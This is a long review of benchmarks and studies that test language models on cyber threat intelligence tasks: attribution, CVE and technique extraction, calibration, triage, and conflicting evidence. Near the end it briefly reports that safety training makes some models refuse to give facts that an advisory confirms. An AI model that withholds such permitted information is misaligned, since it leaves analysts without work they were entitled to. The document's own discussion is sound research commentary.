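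Another result of the audit seems to conflict with this, but it is weak evidence that one security test can stand in for another. Berriche and colleagues put all the scores in a table of 23 tasks by ten models and looked for a small number of underlying dimensions. A single component explained 95.25% of the variance, and they conclude that most of the tasks measure the same general strength. However, they standardised the columns, which in a table of tasks by models are the models, so the component may mainly reflect that all ten models score low on the same tasks. No model got more than 9% on CTIBench's technique task, and none got less than 68% on any part of RedSage-Bench. The standardised scores fit this reading better, since the correlation between the models' results on SecEval and on CTIBench's CWE task is only about 0.37.

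### Aliases and partial credit

Attribution is hard to score because security companies give the same group different names. APT28 and Fancy Bear are one group, but a program that only compares text would mark one of them wrong. A typical remedy, used by *Minerva* (2026), a method for training models on threat intelligence, is to ignore capitalization and punctuation and accept any alias in the group's ATT&CK profile.

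Alias lists are unreliable. Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025), in *Hesperus is Phosphorus*, collected 3,287 names from 15 sources and linked those that any published list treats as equivalent. Most of the resulting 977 clusters contain a single name, but the largest has 520, all connected in some way with China's military. If one list equates A with B and another equates B with C, all three names fall into one cluster, so a single mistake can merge two separate groups. Roa and colleagues found equivalences that are false. A marking program that uses a long alias list may therefore accept wrong answers, while a short list makes it reject right ones.

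The lists also go out of date. In July 2026 Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* gave new names to several dozen groups, including LAKE RELIC for APT28. A program with an older list would mark that name wrong, which would mostly lower the scores of models with recent training data or web search. Google says exact matches between different companies' groups are rarely possible, because each company sees different activity. Microsoft presents the table of names it drew up with CrowdStrike as a translation aid, not a common standard.

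Partial credit makes the scores even harder to compare. Llama-3.3 blamed a group called Transparent Tribe for a campaign by SideCopy. This answer is wrong under CTIBench's strict rule but counts as "plausible" under its lenient one. Llama-3.3 got 22 of the task's 50 questions right under the strict rule and 35 (70%) under the lenient one. On AthenaBench, which has no lenient rule, it scored zero. Berriche and colleagues attribute this 70-point gap mainly to the scoring, but the two tests also use different reports. Under the audit's common strict rule, GPT-5.4 still got 70% on CTIBench and 30% on AthenaBench, so a good part of the difference must come from the questions.

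When a task calls for a list of answers, the scoring rule can hide most of what a model gets right. Alam and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo an F1 of 63.9 on CTIBench's technique task in 2024. The audit marks each list as a whole right or wrong, and the much newer GPT-5.4 gets 5% on the same 60 descriptions. An incomplete answer key can also hide correct answers. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) examined what models had extracted from full-length threat reports and found that 19.9% of the apparent false positives were relevant items missing from the key.

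### A second model as judge

Fixed matching rules work worst on free text. *Ranked by the Matcher* (Hakim and Song, 2026) compared ten systems that turn threat reports into short statements, each linking two things, such as a group and its malware. Scoring one fixed set of statements under eight matching rules gave F1 scores from 0.16 to 0.70. Changing the rule reversed which system scored higher in 11 of the 45 pairs. No mechanical rule agreed with human reviewers more than 70% of the time, while a language model acting as judge agreed with them far more often.

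The audit's standardised pipeline uses such a judge. GPT-5.4 copies out the final answer from each output and marks it, under instructions not to guess or improve what the model wrote. In one output, for instance, Llama-3.3 named the right weakness early on but then switched between others without giving a final answer, so the judge recorded none.

Two people checked the judge, GPT-5.4, on 120 difficult cases where it had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple matching program, and it was right on 113. Human reviewers found no errors in a random sample of 80 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the other nine models' answers to 22 of the tasks and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 showed little sign of favouring its own answers, scoring only 0.22 points higher under its own marking than under Claude's.

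The human checks are the better evidence here, because two models can make the same mistake. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The overlap may be smaller in the audit, because marking against a key is less subjective than picking the better of two answers. Adding more judges does little to fix the problem, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that the size of a panel matters less than whether its members' errors are independent.

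Other security benchmarks have checked their judges against experts. Three threat-intelligence specialists marked 115 claims from CTIConnect, and Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with those of the judge, GPT-4. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.85 between the judge and the experts and 0.93 among the experts. For *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how agents respond to break-ins, a security expert marked a sample of the work without seeing the judges' scores. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the expert's and were slightly lower.

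### What standardising cannot settle

Berriche and colleagues present their pipeline as a way to find faults, not as the correct one. They list four of its choices that others could reasonably make differently: using a model to find the answer, counting unreadable answers as wrong, giving no credit for related groups, and marking what the tested model writes instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options. On RedSage-Bench, comparing probabilities raises Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowers Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

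The first choice assumes that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test whether a model follows a format. This is sensible for comparing knowledge, but some jobs need the format. If the hospital's ticketing software reads a CVSS vector from the last line of a model's output and the vector is elsewhere, the ticket has no severity score, even if the vector is correct. A buyer planning such a use would also want the strict score.

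Berriche and colleagues sometimes had to build the baseline for their comparison themselves. SecBench's makers released questions but no prompt, settings or marking program, so the average gain of 22.1 points on SecBench is the difference between two pipelines that the auditors built. They also did not repeat their runs to see how much a score varies by chance. On CyberMetric, switching Primus-Merged from always choosing the most likely next word to the random sampling described in the benchmark's paper changed the marks on 274 of the 500 questions and raised its score from 17.2% to 57.2%.

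Berriche and colleagues point out that a reliably scored benchmark may still not test a realistic task. After their repairs, all ten models score between 85% and 96% on CyberMetric, where nearly all the questions test recall. Even if the hospital's analysts trusted those scores, they might not know which model would help them with an odd domain in the proxy log.

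## Short excerpts and full-length threat reports

The hospital's analysts may have to read several long reports to find out how an odd domain is connected to QakBot. Many early studies of language models for this work tested them on a sentence or a paragraph. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) lists five such studies, whose inputs averaged between 18 and 163 words. The reports in its own test average 3,009 words, and the longest has 21,569.

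### Four facts from each report

Mezzi and colleagues used 350 reports on campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020, with reference answers from an existing dataset that researchers had checked by hand. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 each read whole reports and extracted the actor (the group responsible), the campaign (the group plus the campaign's start date), the CVE numbers of the vulnerabilities the group exploited, and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). The models chose the attack vector from a fixed list with options such as "spear-phishing attachment" and "supply chain compromise".

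The team tested the models first without examples, then with a few labelled snippets in the prompt, and finally after fine-tuning, which means further training on part of the data. One snippet paired the use of legitimate credentials with the label "valid accounts". The team used 70% of the reports for examples and training and the other 30%, about 105 reports, for testing. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral, in that order.

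| Field | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.61 / 0.58 |
| Actor | 0.87 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 0.80 / 0.68 |
| CVE | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Attack vector | 0.62 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.67 / 0.87 / 0.67 |

Without examples, the models named the threat actor about as well as earlier studies had reported for short texts, where precision was between 0.83 and 0.89. They did worse on the other fields. They found 87–90% of the correct CVE numbers, but about three in ten of the CVE numbers they gave were wrong. A team that used such a list to decide what to patch would spend time on flaws the attackers didn't use and miss about one in ten of those they did use.

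Examples improved the CVE results and lowered the actor scores. With only 105 test reports, a score near 0.75 has a margin of error of about eight points, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Fine-tuning had larger effects, lowering every model's campaign score by at least 14 points and raising Gemini's attack-vector score by 16. However, the fine-tuned GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores in every field, which is unlikely for two different models, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

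In a second task, the models received only a group's name and description and had to supply other facts from memory. Their F1 for the CVEs a group had exploited was between 0.08 and 0.19, far below their scores when given a report.

### Why true details cause errors

A threat report usually covers more than one attack. It may describe the group's earlier campaigns, other groups that use the same method, and vulnerabilities that played no part in the incident. A report that attributes the hospital's intrusion to TA577, for example, might mention that TA551 and Storm-1811 have also used QakBot. If a model names all three groups as the attackers, two of its three answers are wrong, even though it copied every name correctly. If it names only Storm-1811, it attributes the attack to the wrong group and misses TA577.

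Mezzi and colleagues show a model that extracts every field correctly from one paragraph of a report but, when given the whole report, returns several groups and several start dates where there should be one of each.

Qian measured how common such errors are, using the same reports and newer models. Two language models from other companies labelled a sample of 360 items that DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash had extracted. When the sample was weighted to represent all the errors, about 66% were background mentions, items that were in the report but did not belong to the incident. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. Software that checks whether each extracted item appears in the source would therefore catch very few errors. An analyst has to read enough of the report to see what role each item plays.

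None of this proves that length itself does the damage. Mezzi and colleagues compare their results with other people's tests, which used different texts and models. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, offer a cleaner comparison. Their system extracts ATT&CK techniques from full reports in four steps:

1. A model splits the report into single actions.
2. A word-matching program finds the few sentences that best support each action.
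3. The model proposes several techniques for the action, seeing only those sentences.
4. The model checks each proposal against the sentences and ATT&CK's definition, and keeps those it rates at 0.7 or higher.

With GPT-4o, the system reached 82% precision and 96% recall on 150 reports. When Cheng and colleagues removed the second step, so that the model saw the whole report while proposing and checking, precision fell by 9 points and recall by 18. The extra text probably caused the drop, since the model and the reports were the same.

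Short input can still be hard to classify. Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, tested seven open models on 2,076 sentences from 83 real incident reports. The sentences averaged 18 words, and each prompt listed all 211 possible techniques. The best model, DeepSeek-V2.5, had an F1 of only 0.22. Over a third of the sentences described no technique, and 40% of the rest described more than one. Many earlier tests used sentences with exactly one technique, so their high scores are partly due to that selection as well as to the short input. A sentence on its own can also be harder to classify than a full report, because the detail that clarifies it may be in the next paragraph.

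### Asking the same question again

An analyst who runs the same report through a model twice may get two different lists of CVEs to patch. To see how much results vary, Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, using the settings that should make a model most consistent. They then drew repeated random samples from the ten scores, averaged each sample, and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these averages as their confidence interval.

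The researchers conclude that the models are inconsistent, but the intervals for extraction are narrow, at most 0.02 wide. GPT-4o's interval for F1 on CVEs, for example, was 0.81 to 0.82 with examples in the prompt. The intervals were wider, up to 0.06, when models answered from memory. Some scores in the main results fall outside their own intervals. GPT-4o's campaign score with examples is 0.72, but its interval is 0.69 to 0.70. The researchers published no intervals for prompts without examples.

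These intervals describe the average over all the test reports, which can stay stable even when the answers for individual reports change. If a model drops a correct CVE from one report on its second run but finds one it had missed in another, its F1 stays the same, but the teams relying on those two reports get different advice than they did from the first run.

*From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes a test in which five models, the newest of them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted IoCs from reports and labelled each one. One label records whether a domain belongs to the attackers or is a legitimate site they broke into. Even at the most consistent settings, models sometimes switched labels between runs when the report was ambiguous. Switching did not lower the score, because the experts who wrote the answer key had accepted more than one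 label in these cases. The label matters to the hospital, which could block an attacker's domain outright but might need to block only certain pages on a supplier's hacked website.

### Confidence and correctness

If a model's confidence were reliable, a security team could accept its surest answers and check only the rest. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far this is from being true. The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

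ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum is over all bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, without bins, where p is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Zero is the best value on both measures.

Suppose a model extracts ten CVE numbers. It is 90% confident in six of them, and three of those are right. It is 60% confident in the other four, and three of those are right. Accuracy in the 90% bin is 50%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.40. Accuracy in the 60% bin is 75%, so the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30, and the Brier score is 0.33. A team that accepted only answers with confidence above 80% would accept three wrong CVEs and set aside three right ones.

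Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each field by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to the words and word fragments of its answer. These probabilities were not available for the other two models. The table gives ECE first, then the Brier score.

| Field | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Actor | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
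| CVE | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.58 |

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's CVE figures are close to those of the invented model above. A model that gave 50% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25, better than GPT-4o's 0.32. Adding examples improved GPT-4o's CVE answers but made its confidence in them less reliable.

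The attack-vector row is hard to interpret. With the usual ten bins, an ECE of 0.13 allows a Brier score of at most about 0.40, so the two columns probably use different calculations. ECE also ignores the direction of the error. Mezzi and colleagues' claim that the models are overconfident is plausible, but an underconfident model could produce the same figures.

Qian asked newer models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.53 and 0.94, because stated confidence averaged 80–90% or more while few answers matched the key. Measuring confidence by how often an answer recurred in five further runs worked better, with an ECE of 0.16–0.21 for CVEs. Among the 30% of CVE answers that recurred most often, precision was about 0.18, compared with about 0.06 overall. Ranking CVE answers by recurrence is therefore useful for deciding what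 to check first, but more than four in five of these top answers were still wrong by the key. When actor answers were ranked the same way, 11 of the first 13 were wrong.

### A test built from analysts' daily work

Extraction is one part of an analyst's job. CyberThreat-Eval, which Chen and colleagues built from the daily work of a threat intelligence team at Microsoft, covers triage, follow-up search and drafting. They tested GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on the company's security data.

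In the triage task, a model reads short descriptions of 488 articles and accepts or rejects each article. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.36, which imply the following counts.

| | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| Irrelevant | 175 | 214 | 389 |

A reviewer would have 273 articles to check instead of 488, and 175 of them would be irrelevant. If judging an article takes five minutes, triage would fall from about 41 hours to 23, with one relevant article missed. This saves time only if someone checks the articles GPT-4o accepts before they are analyzed. Otherwise, analysts could spend hours on each irrelevant one. GPT-4o also gave accepted articles a priority from 1 to 5, which matched the analysts' choice 57% of the time.

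When GPT-4o read the full articles instead of the descriptions, it found all 99 relevant ones, but its precision fell to 0.30, so it would also have forwarded about 227 irrelevant articles. Precision fell for the other three models too. The full text gives a model more grounds for classifying an article as relevant.

In the follow-up search, the models started from 55 articles and looked for other pages about the same incidents. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per article that added something new, and its fine-tuned version found 0.4. A language model judged whether each page added new facts or analysis. Its instructions did not include checking whether the page was about the same incident, so these averages may include pages that an analyst would discard.

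Results in the drafting stage varied widely. About 82% of the IoCs that GPT-4o extracted were correct. In one error, the model mistook a commit ID, which identifies a version of source code, for the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are often 40-character strings of digits and letters, so they can look identical. The published results do not include recall for IoCs, which would show how many the models missed.

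GPT-4o did much worse on ATT&CK techniques, with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.23. For every 100 techniques the analysts identified, it proposed about 81, of which 23 were correct. A reviewer would have to reject 58 and then find the 77 missing ones, so the draft may save no time. o3-mini had higher precision (0.35) but lower recall (0.18).

### Scoring written summaries

The models also wrote two short texts about each incident, one on who was behind it and one on its root cause. GPT-4o scored these texts from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Its own root-cause texts scored between 3.4 and 3.9, and o3-mini's scored between 4.4 and 4.8. GPT-4o's texts on the attackers scored about 1.5 for relevance and accuracy. They were often a single sentence that was correct but had too little detail to be useful.

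Chen and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time on about 100 examples. They had revised the judge's instructions twice in response to the experts' comments, so agreement on new examples might be lower. For the attacker texts, the scores of o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on each of the six criteria. One set may be a copying error, which makes the apparent benefit of fine-tuning doubtful.

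The team used a judge because the standard automatic measures compare wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in a summary and a reference text, even with gaps. BERTScore uses a language model to match words by meaning. In one example, two summaries describe Water Gamayun, a group that exploited a flaw in a Windows management tool.

| | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Analysts' verdict |
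|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.710 | 0.342 | Too sparse to act on |
| Longer summary | 0.715 | 0.306 | Preferred |

The short summary closely follows the article's wording, which raises its ROUGE-L score. The longer one adds background, such as how long the group has been active, and mentions the security update that fixes the flaw. Analysts can use this information, but ROUGE-L penalises words that are not in the reference. Word overlap is also poor at catching serious mistakes, since a wrong CVE number changes only one word. This single pair shows that the measures can rank two summaries in the wrong order, but not how often they disagree with analysts.

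### Newer models on full reports

GPT-4o, the main model in both studies, came out in 2024. Several groups have since tested newer models on whole reports, mostly to see how well they extract ATT&CK techniques. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) compared older and newer OpenAI models on two public datasets, TRAM2 (31 test reports) and AnnoCTR (34). Each model read each full report once. The AnnoCTR scores also cover tactics, groups and software.

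| Model | TRAM2: precision / recall / F1 | AnnoCTR: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 / 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.26 / 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 / 0.51 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.65 / 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 / 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.74 / 0.60 |

On AnnoCTR the newer models are far better. On TRAM2 they find more of the right techniques, but about two in three of their answers are still wrong. Jin and Shin attribute this to the models accepting techniques that are plausible but unsupported. The answer key is probably also part of the problem, because the original TRAM data covers only 50 techniques and Cheng and colleagues found many wrong and missing labels in it. Fine-tuning a small model on TRAM2's own labels raised precision to 0.68, twice GPT-5.5's figure. The small model is unlikely to understand attacks better than GPT-5.5, but it can learn what this dataset's annotators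 tended to label.

Differences between tests can be larger than differences between models. GPT-4o has an F1 of 0.25 for identifying techniques in CyberThreat-Eval and 0.58 on the 150 reports in the CTI2TTP study, where it reasons step by step in a single pass. The CTI2TTP test is easier because it ignores sub-techniques. On the same 150 reports, the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 and 0.68, seven and ten points higher than GPT-4o.

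Splitting the report into passages raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.87, a larger gain than switching to a newer model gave. The same system improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by only six points. It lowered Gemini's score by six points because Gemini approved too many of its own proposals. A stricter threshold raised Gemini's F1 to 0.71, but Cheng and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. A buyer would have to reset the threshold for each new model.

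Qian comes closest to repeating the test on the 350 reports. Two inexpensive models and the larger GPT-6.1-Sol found most of the right groups, CVEs and attack vectors, with recall between 0.81 and 0.99. Their precision was only between 0.03 and 0.34, but Qian counted every mention as an answer, while the answer key lists only the main items of each campaign, so these figures cannot show that models have become less precise since 2025. GPT-6.1-Sol had much the same problem with background mentions as the cheaper models. Asking only for the main group improved the results for groups, but similar changes to the prompt did not improve the results for CVEs.

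Newer models save reading time. In SentinelOne's test, analysts took 41 minutes per report to extract and label the IoCs, while the models averaged 3.3 minutes, not counting the time an analyst would need to check their output. The models missed IoCs in dense tables, especially where the columns had no clear labels.

Analysts also have to write reports from raw evidence, before anyone else has described the attack. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attacks. The models separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, but they recovered only a fraction of the indicators of compromise (IoCs) that experts had labelled.

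None of these later studies repeats Microsoft's triage, follow-up search or summary tasks, or the calibration test based on word probabilities, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026. It is therefore unclear whether a current model would still forward 175 irrelevant articles to find 98 useful ones.

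## Conflicting, misleading and outdated threat evidence

An analyst at the hospital who looks up the odd domain may find one report that links it to TA577, another that links it to TA551 and a third that is two years out of date. Most benchmarks avoid this situation by supplying one accurate text with one correct answer. Meng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue that conflicting and outdated evidence like this is the main obstacle for language models in threat intelligence, ahead of general weaknesses such as inventing facts.

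### How the researchers sorted the failures

Meng and colleagues took their test material from four benchmarks, public databases and vendors' advisories. Three of the benchmarks are about security threats, and the fourth, SWE-Bench, is about repairing ordinary software bugs. They arranged the material into 28 tasks of 900 to 4,100 cases each, in which models link attacks to groups, recommend patches and spot false flags, which are traces that attackers plant to incriminate someone else.

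The researchers tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven models with security training. They call the security-trained models "agents", although the prompt told every model to work only from the supplied material and not to browse. GPT-5 named the right group in 89% of cases, while Lily-Cybersecurity-7B, a small security-trained model, did so in 41%. False flags were harder. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.68 and Lily had 0.29.

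Many of the tasks ask for free text, so the team first had to decide which answers were failures. A program scored each answer by its similarity to a reference and grouped the answers into bands by score. People read a few answers in each band to find which scores meant success. The program then labelled the rest, except for borderline cases, which people judged. Annotators then read a small set of failures and listed the causes. A model assigned each remaining failure to one of these causes or to "other", and the annotators reviewed those marked "other", adding new causes until no more appeared.

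The final list has 15 types of failure. Four models voted on the type of each failure, then voted again after receiving one another's votes. People decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their votes, which made up less than 1.8% of the total.

Three of the four voting models were also among those tested. Meng and colleagues compared the method's totals with those of human annotators and found them close. For one common type of failure, the method gave 15.5% and the annotators 15.7%. But similar totals do not show that the method and the annotators put the same failures in the same category, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

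### Three causes of failure

Spurious association means treating a shared tool or server as proof of who the attacker is. In one case, two groups exploited the same flaw in F5 BIG-IP network devices (CVE-2022-1388). Both used a publicly available attack script, and for a time they shared IP addresses at a hosting company that tolerates criminal customers. One group also deliberately copied the other's working rhythm. Although the groups used different malware against different industries, the attribution system assigned both campaigns to one group.

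Human analysts make this mistake too. Roa and colleagues recount that analysts once attributed all intrusions with Winnti, a remote-control trojan, to a single "Winnti Group", and later found that several groups used it. Attackers also exploit this mistake. Jin and Shin cite Olympic Destroyer, 2018 malware that the group Sandworm built to look like the work of another group, Lazarus. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 attack test networks in the style of five known groups, warns that attackers who share AI agents will leave increasingly similar traces.

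Contradictory sources cause a different kind of error. Two reports described overlapping servers and malware in attacks that exploited SMBGhost (CVE-2020-0796), a flaw in Windows file sharing. One report blamed a group that the paper calls Beta, because the domain names fit Beta's naming habits. The other blamed Gamma, because the malware contained modules similar to Gamma's. A model that had to reconcile the reports switched between Beta and Gamma within its answer, and in one case merged them into a single group, but the attackers' targets and how they spread through a network indicated two separate campaigns.

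The third cause is poor generalisation to new threats. One campaign used Follina (CVE-2022-30190), a flaw that lets a Microsoft Office document run malicious code. The campaign combined the methods of two known groups with a new way of moving between machines. The model chose the known group that the campaign most resembled, when "unknown" would have been a better answer. Forecasts can fail in the same way. For attacks on a flaw in Outlook, the security-trained model Cyber-Zero predicted Cobalt Strike, as the hospital's team did, but the attackers had switched to a tool called BumbleBee.

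The table gives the share of all cases in which each cause appeared.

| Cause | General models | Security-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious association | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory sources | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Poor generalisation | 33.7% | 31.1% |

The rates for general models add up to 90%, but one case can count under several causes, so the models did not necessarily fail in 90% of cases. The 2023 attacks on MOVEit, a file-transfer product, count under all three causes. The analysis first treated the attacks as generic web-server exploitation. It then attributed them to a group called Silence because of a downloader found in the attacks, although later evidence pointed to Cl0p. Finally, it underestimated the damage by assuming a single victim, as in a typical ransomware case.

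At least one figure for the security-trained models is wrong. Confounding factors are a type of spurious association in which things occur together without one explaining the other. The rate for confounding factors is 17.7%, but the rate for all spurious associations is 11.6%. Even if the types overlap, no single type can have a higher rate than the whole category. The apparent advantage of security training here is therefore doubtful.

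### Answers that change after the test is written

A fixed answer key hides many of these problems. For example, a key written when analysts still believed in a single Winnti Group would now reward a wrong answer and penalise a correct one.

The likelihood that attackers will exploit a vulnerability can change much faster. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability of exploitation within a set period. *CYLENS* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CVE-2024-27956, whose score rose from 0.31% to 55.37% on 15 February 2025. An answer key from the week before would count advice to delay the patch as correct.

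Sources can also disagree at the same time. In a case from Meng and colleagues, one source rated the severity of the Exchange flaw CVE-2021-26855 as critical, while a vendor's risk model rated it as medium. Their system predicted exploitation in some runs and gave the flaw low priority in others. An answer key that listed only one of the ratings would not show why the system's output varied.

Roa and colleagues found that groups with more public reports also have more names, so aliases cause the most trouble for the best-known groups. Some names begin as temporary labels for a cluster of activity, and a vendor may later discover that the cluster contains several groups.

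Meng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving each case a cut-off date and allowing models to reply that they need more context. But most of the scores are based on comparing the answer with a single reference, so a model that accurately described a disagreement between two vendors could lose the mark.

### Old and newly disclosed threats

Liu and colleagues compared the same models on old and new threats. Their own system, CyLens, combines Llama models further trained on threat reports with web search and other tools. The old set has about 26,500 threats disclosed between 2015 and 2024, and the new set has about 3,600 from the two months before the test in 2025. The researchers call the new threats "zero-day", a term that usually means flaws attackers exploit before a fix exists. The table gives scores on a 0–100 scale, with the old set first.

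| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | CyLens-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat actor (accuracy) | 48.3 / 40.3 | 57.4 / 55.3 | 87.6 / 83.7 |
| Affected systems (F1) | 47.0 / 41.4 | 58.7 / 51.1 | 89.8 / 87.0 |
| Attackers' servers and domains (F1) | 58.3 / 52.1 | 63.4 / 56.1 | 90.1 / 86.9 |
| Severity level (accuracy) | 59.0 / 46.5 | 69.3 / 63.7 | 96.9 / 91.6 |
| Description of impact (BERTScore) | 76.5 / 78.2 | 78.9 / 80.2 | 90.0 / 88.3 |

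Most scores are lower for new threats than for older ones, but GPT-4o and o1 described the impact of new threats slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggest that a new flaw often does the same damage as an older one, although the product and the attackers' servers may be unfamiliar.

The two sets differ in their mix of threats as well as their age. Cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites, accounts for about 72% of the new threats and 48% of the old ones, which could raise or lower the scores. A recently disclosed threat may also use an old attack method, so the comparison is only a rough test of how models cope with attackers who change their methods.

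### How far the remedies worked

Meng and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy: changing retrieval to improve the material the model reads, and adding reasoning rules to the prompt. The retrieval system puts recent reports first, dates each claim, groups passages that agree, and gives less weight to indicators of compromise (IoCs) that appear in many campaigns. The reasoning rules instruct the model to cite evidence for any group it names, attribute each claim to its source, and lower its confidence or decline to answer if its conclusion rests on details such as the victim's industry.

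The table shows how often five common types of failure occurred in general models.

| Type of failure | No remedy | Retrieval changes | Reasoning rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated evidence against recent evidence | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Conflicting reports | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Confounding factors | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Bias towards widely reported threats | 22.7% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
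| Unseen attack patterns | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Changes to retrieval helped most with outdated and conflicting reports, but helped little with unseen patterns. The CyLens results were similar. Removing web search lowered CyLens-8B's accuracy in naming threat actors by about 3.5 points on both old and new threats, so search was no more useful for the new ones.

The reductions in the table may overstate the benefit. A model can avoid blaming the wrong group by declining to answer, and the results do not show how often models declined. Meng and colleagues also designed the remedies after studying these failures, so the remedies might work less well on new data.

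In another experiment, they tested whether models relied on irrelevant details. They changed details such as the date or the victim's industry, left the attacker's behaviour as it was, and checked whether the answer stayed the same:

consistency = altered versions with the same answer / all altered versions

If a model blames TA577 for the hospital's intrusion and still does so in three of five altered versions, its consistency is 0.6. The method flags answers with low consistency and corrects them by combining the model's answers to the altered versions, giving less weight to uncertain answers. The table shows scores before and after this correction for GPT-5 and an older open model, Mixtral.

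| Task | GPT-5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| False flags (F1) | 0.679 → 0.767 | 0.459 → 0.574 |
| Campaign attribution (accuracy) | 0.712 → 0.760 | 0.607 → 0.682 |
| Threat actor (accuracy) | 0.892 → 0.913 | 0.773 → 0.825 |
| Timeline of events (BLEU) | 0.563 → 0.638 | 0.492 → 0.586 |

All 15 models improved on all 28 tasks. Meng and colleagues take this as confirmation that irrelevant details had misled the models, but combining several answers can reduce random errors whatever their cause. A comparison with repeated answers to the unaltered case would have shown how much the alterations contributed.

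Dates also sometimes matter. If a new date makes the model switch from a named group to "unknown", the method counts this as a failure. For QakBot, the switch could be sensible, because the same traffic a year after the police takeover would be weaker evidence that TA577 was responsible.

### Is the evidence or the model to blame?

Some of these results support Meng and colleagues' claim that the threat landscape is the main bottleneck. Better sources removed most of the errors linked to outdated and conflicting reports, and analysts made the Winnti mistake without a language model. In Liu and colleagues' test, no model predicted the jump in the score of CVE-2024-27956 without news of real-world events, and a human analyst without that news would probably have missed it too.

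The study by Meng and colleagues does not show that the evidence matters more than the model. GPT-5 and Lily had the same evidence, yet their accuracy in naming groups differed by 48 points. Reasoning rules reduced spurious association and poor generalisation more than better sources did. Meng and colleagues also blame flawed reasoning for the failures involving confounding factors. They describe the failures as inherent to the architecture of language models, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim.

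The paper's rules for classifying failures also favour its claim. If an advisory dates the first attacks to June 2024 and the model's answer is 2022, the error is classed as a contradiction between old and new evidence, even if no source gave the earlier date. The model may have misread the advisory. The category for contradictory sources also includes refusals, in which safety training leads a model to withhold a fact that the advisory confirms. The paper puts the SMBGhost case in the same category, which accounts for 12.5% of cases for general models.

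Much of the test material probably contains no conflicting evidence. A question based on a single ATT&CK page still has only one source, even after the researchers rewrote the multiple-choice questions as scenarios. SWE-Bench is even less relevant, because a failed software repair doesn't show how a model handles conflicting threat reports. But it contributes only 2,294 of the roughly 553,000 items in the four benchmarks, so it probably has little effect on the overall rates.

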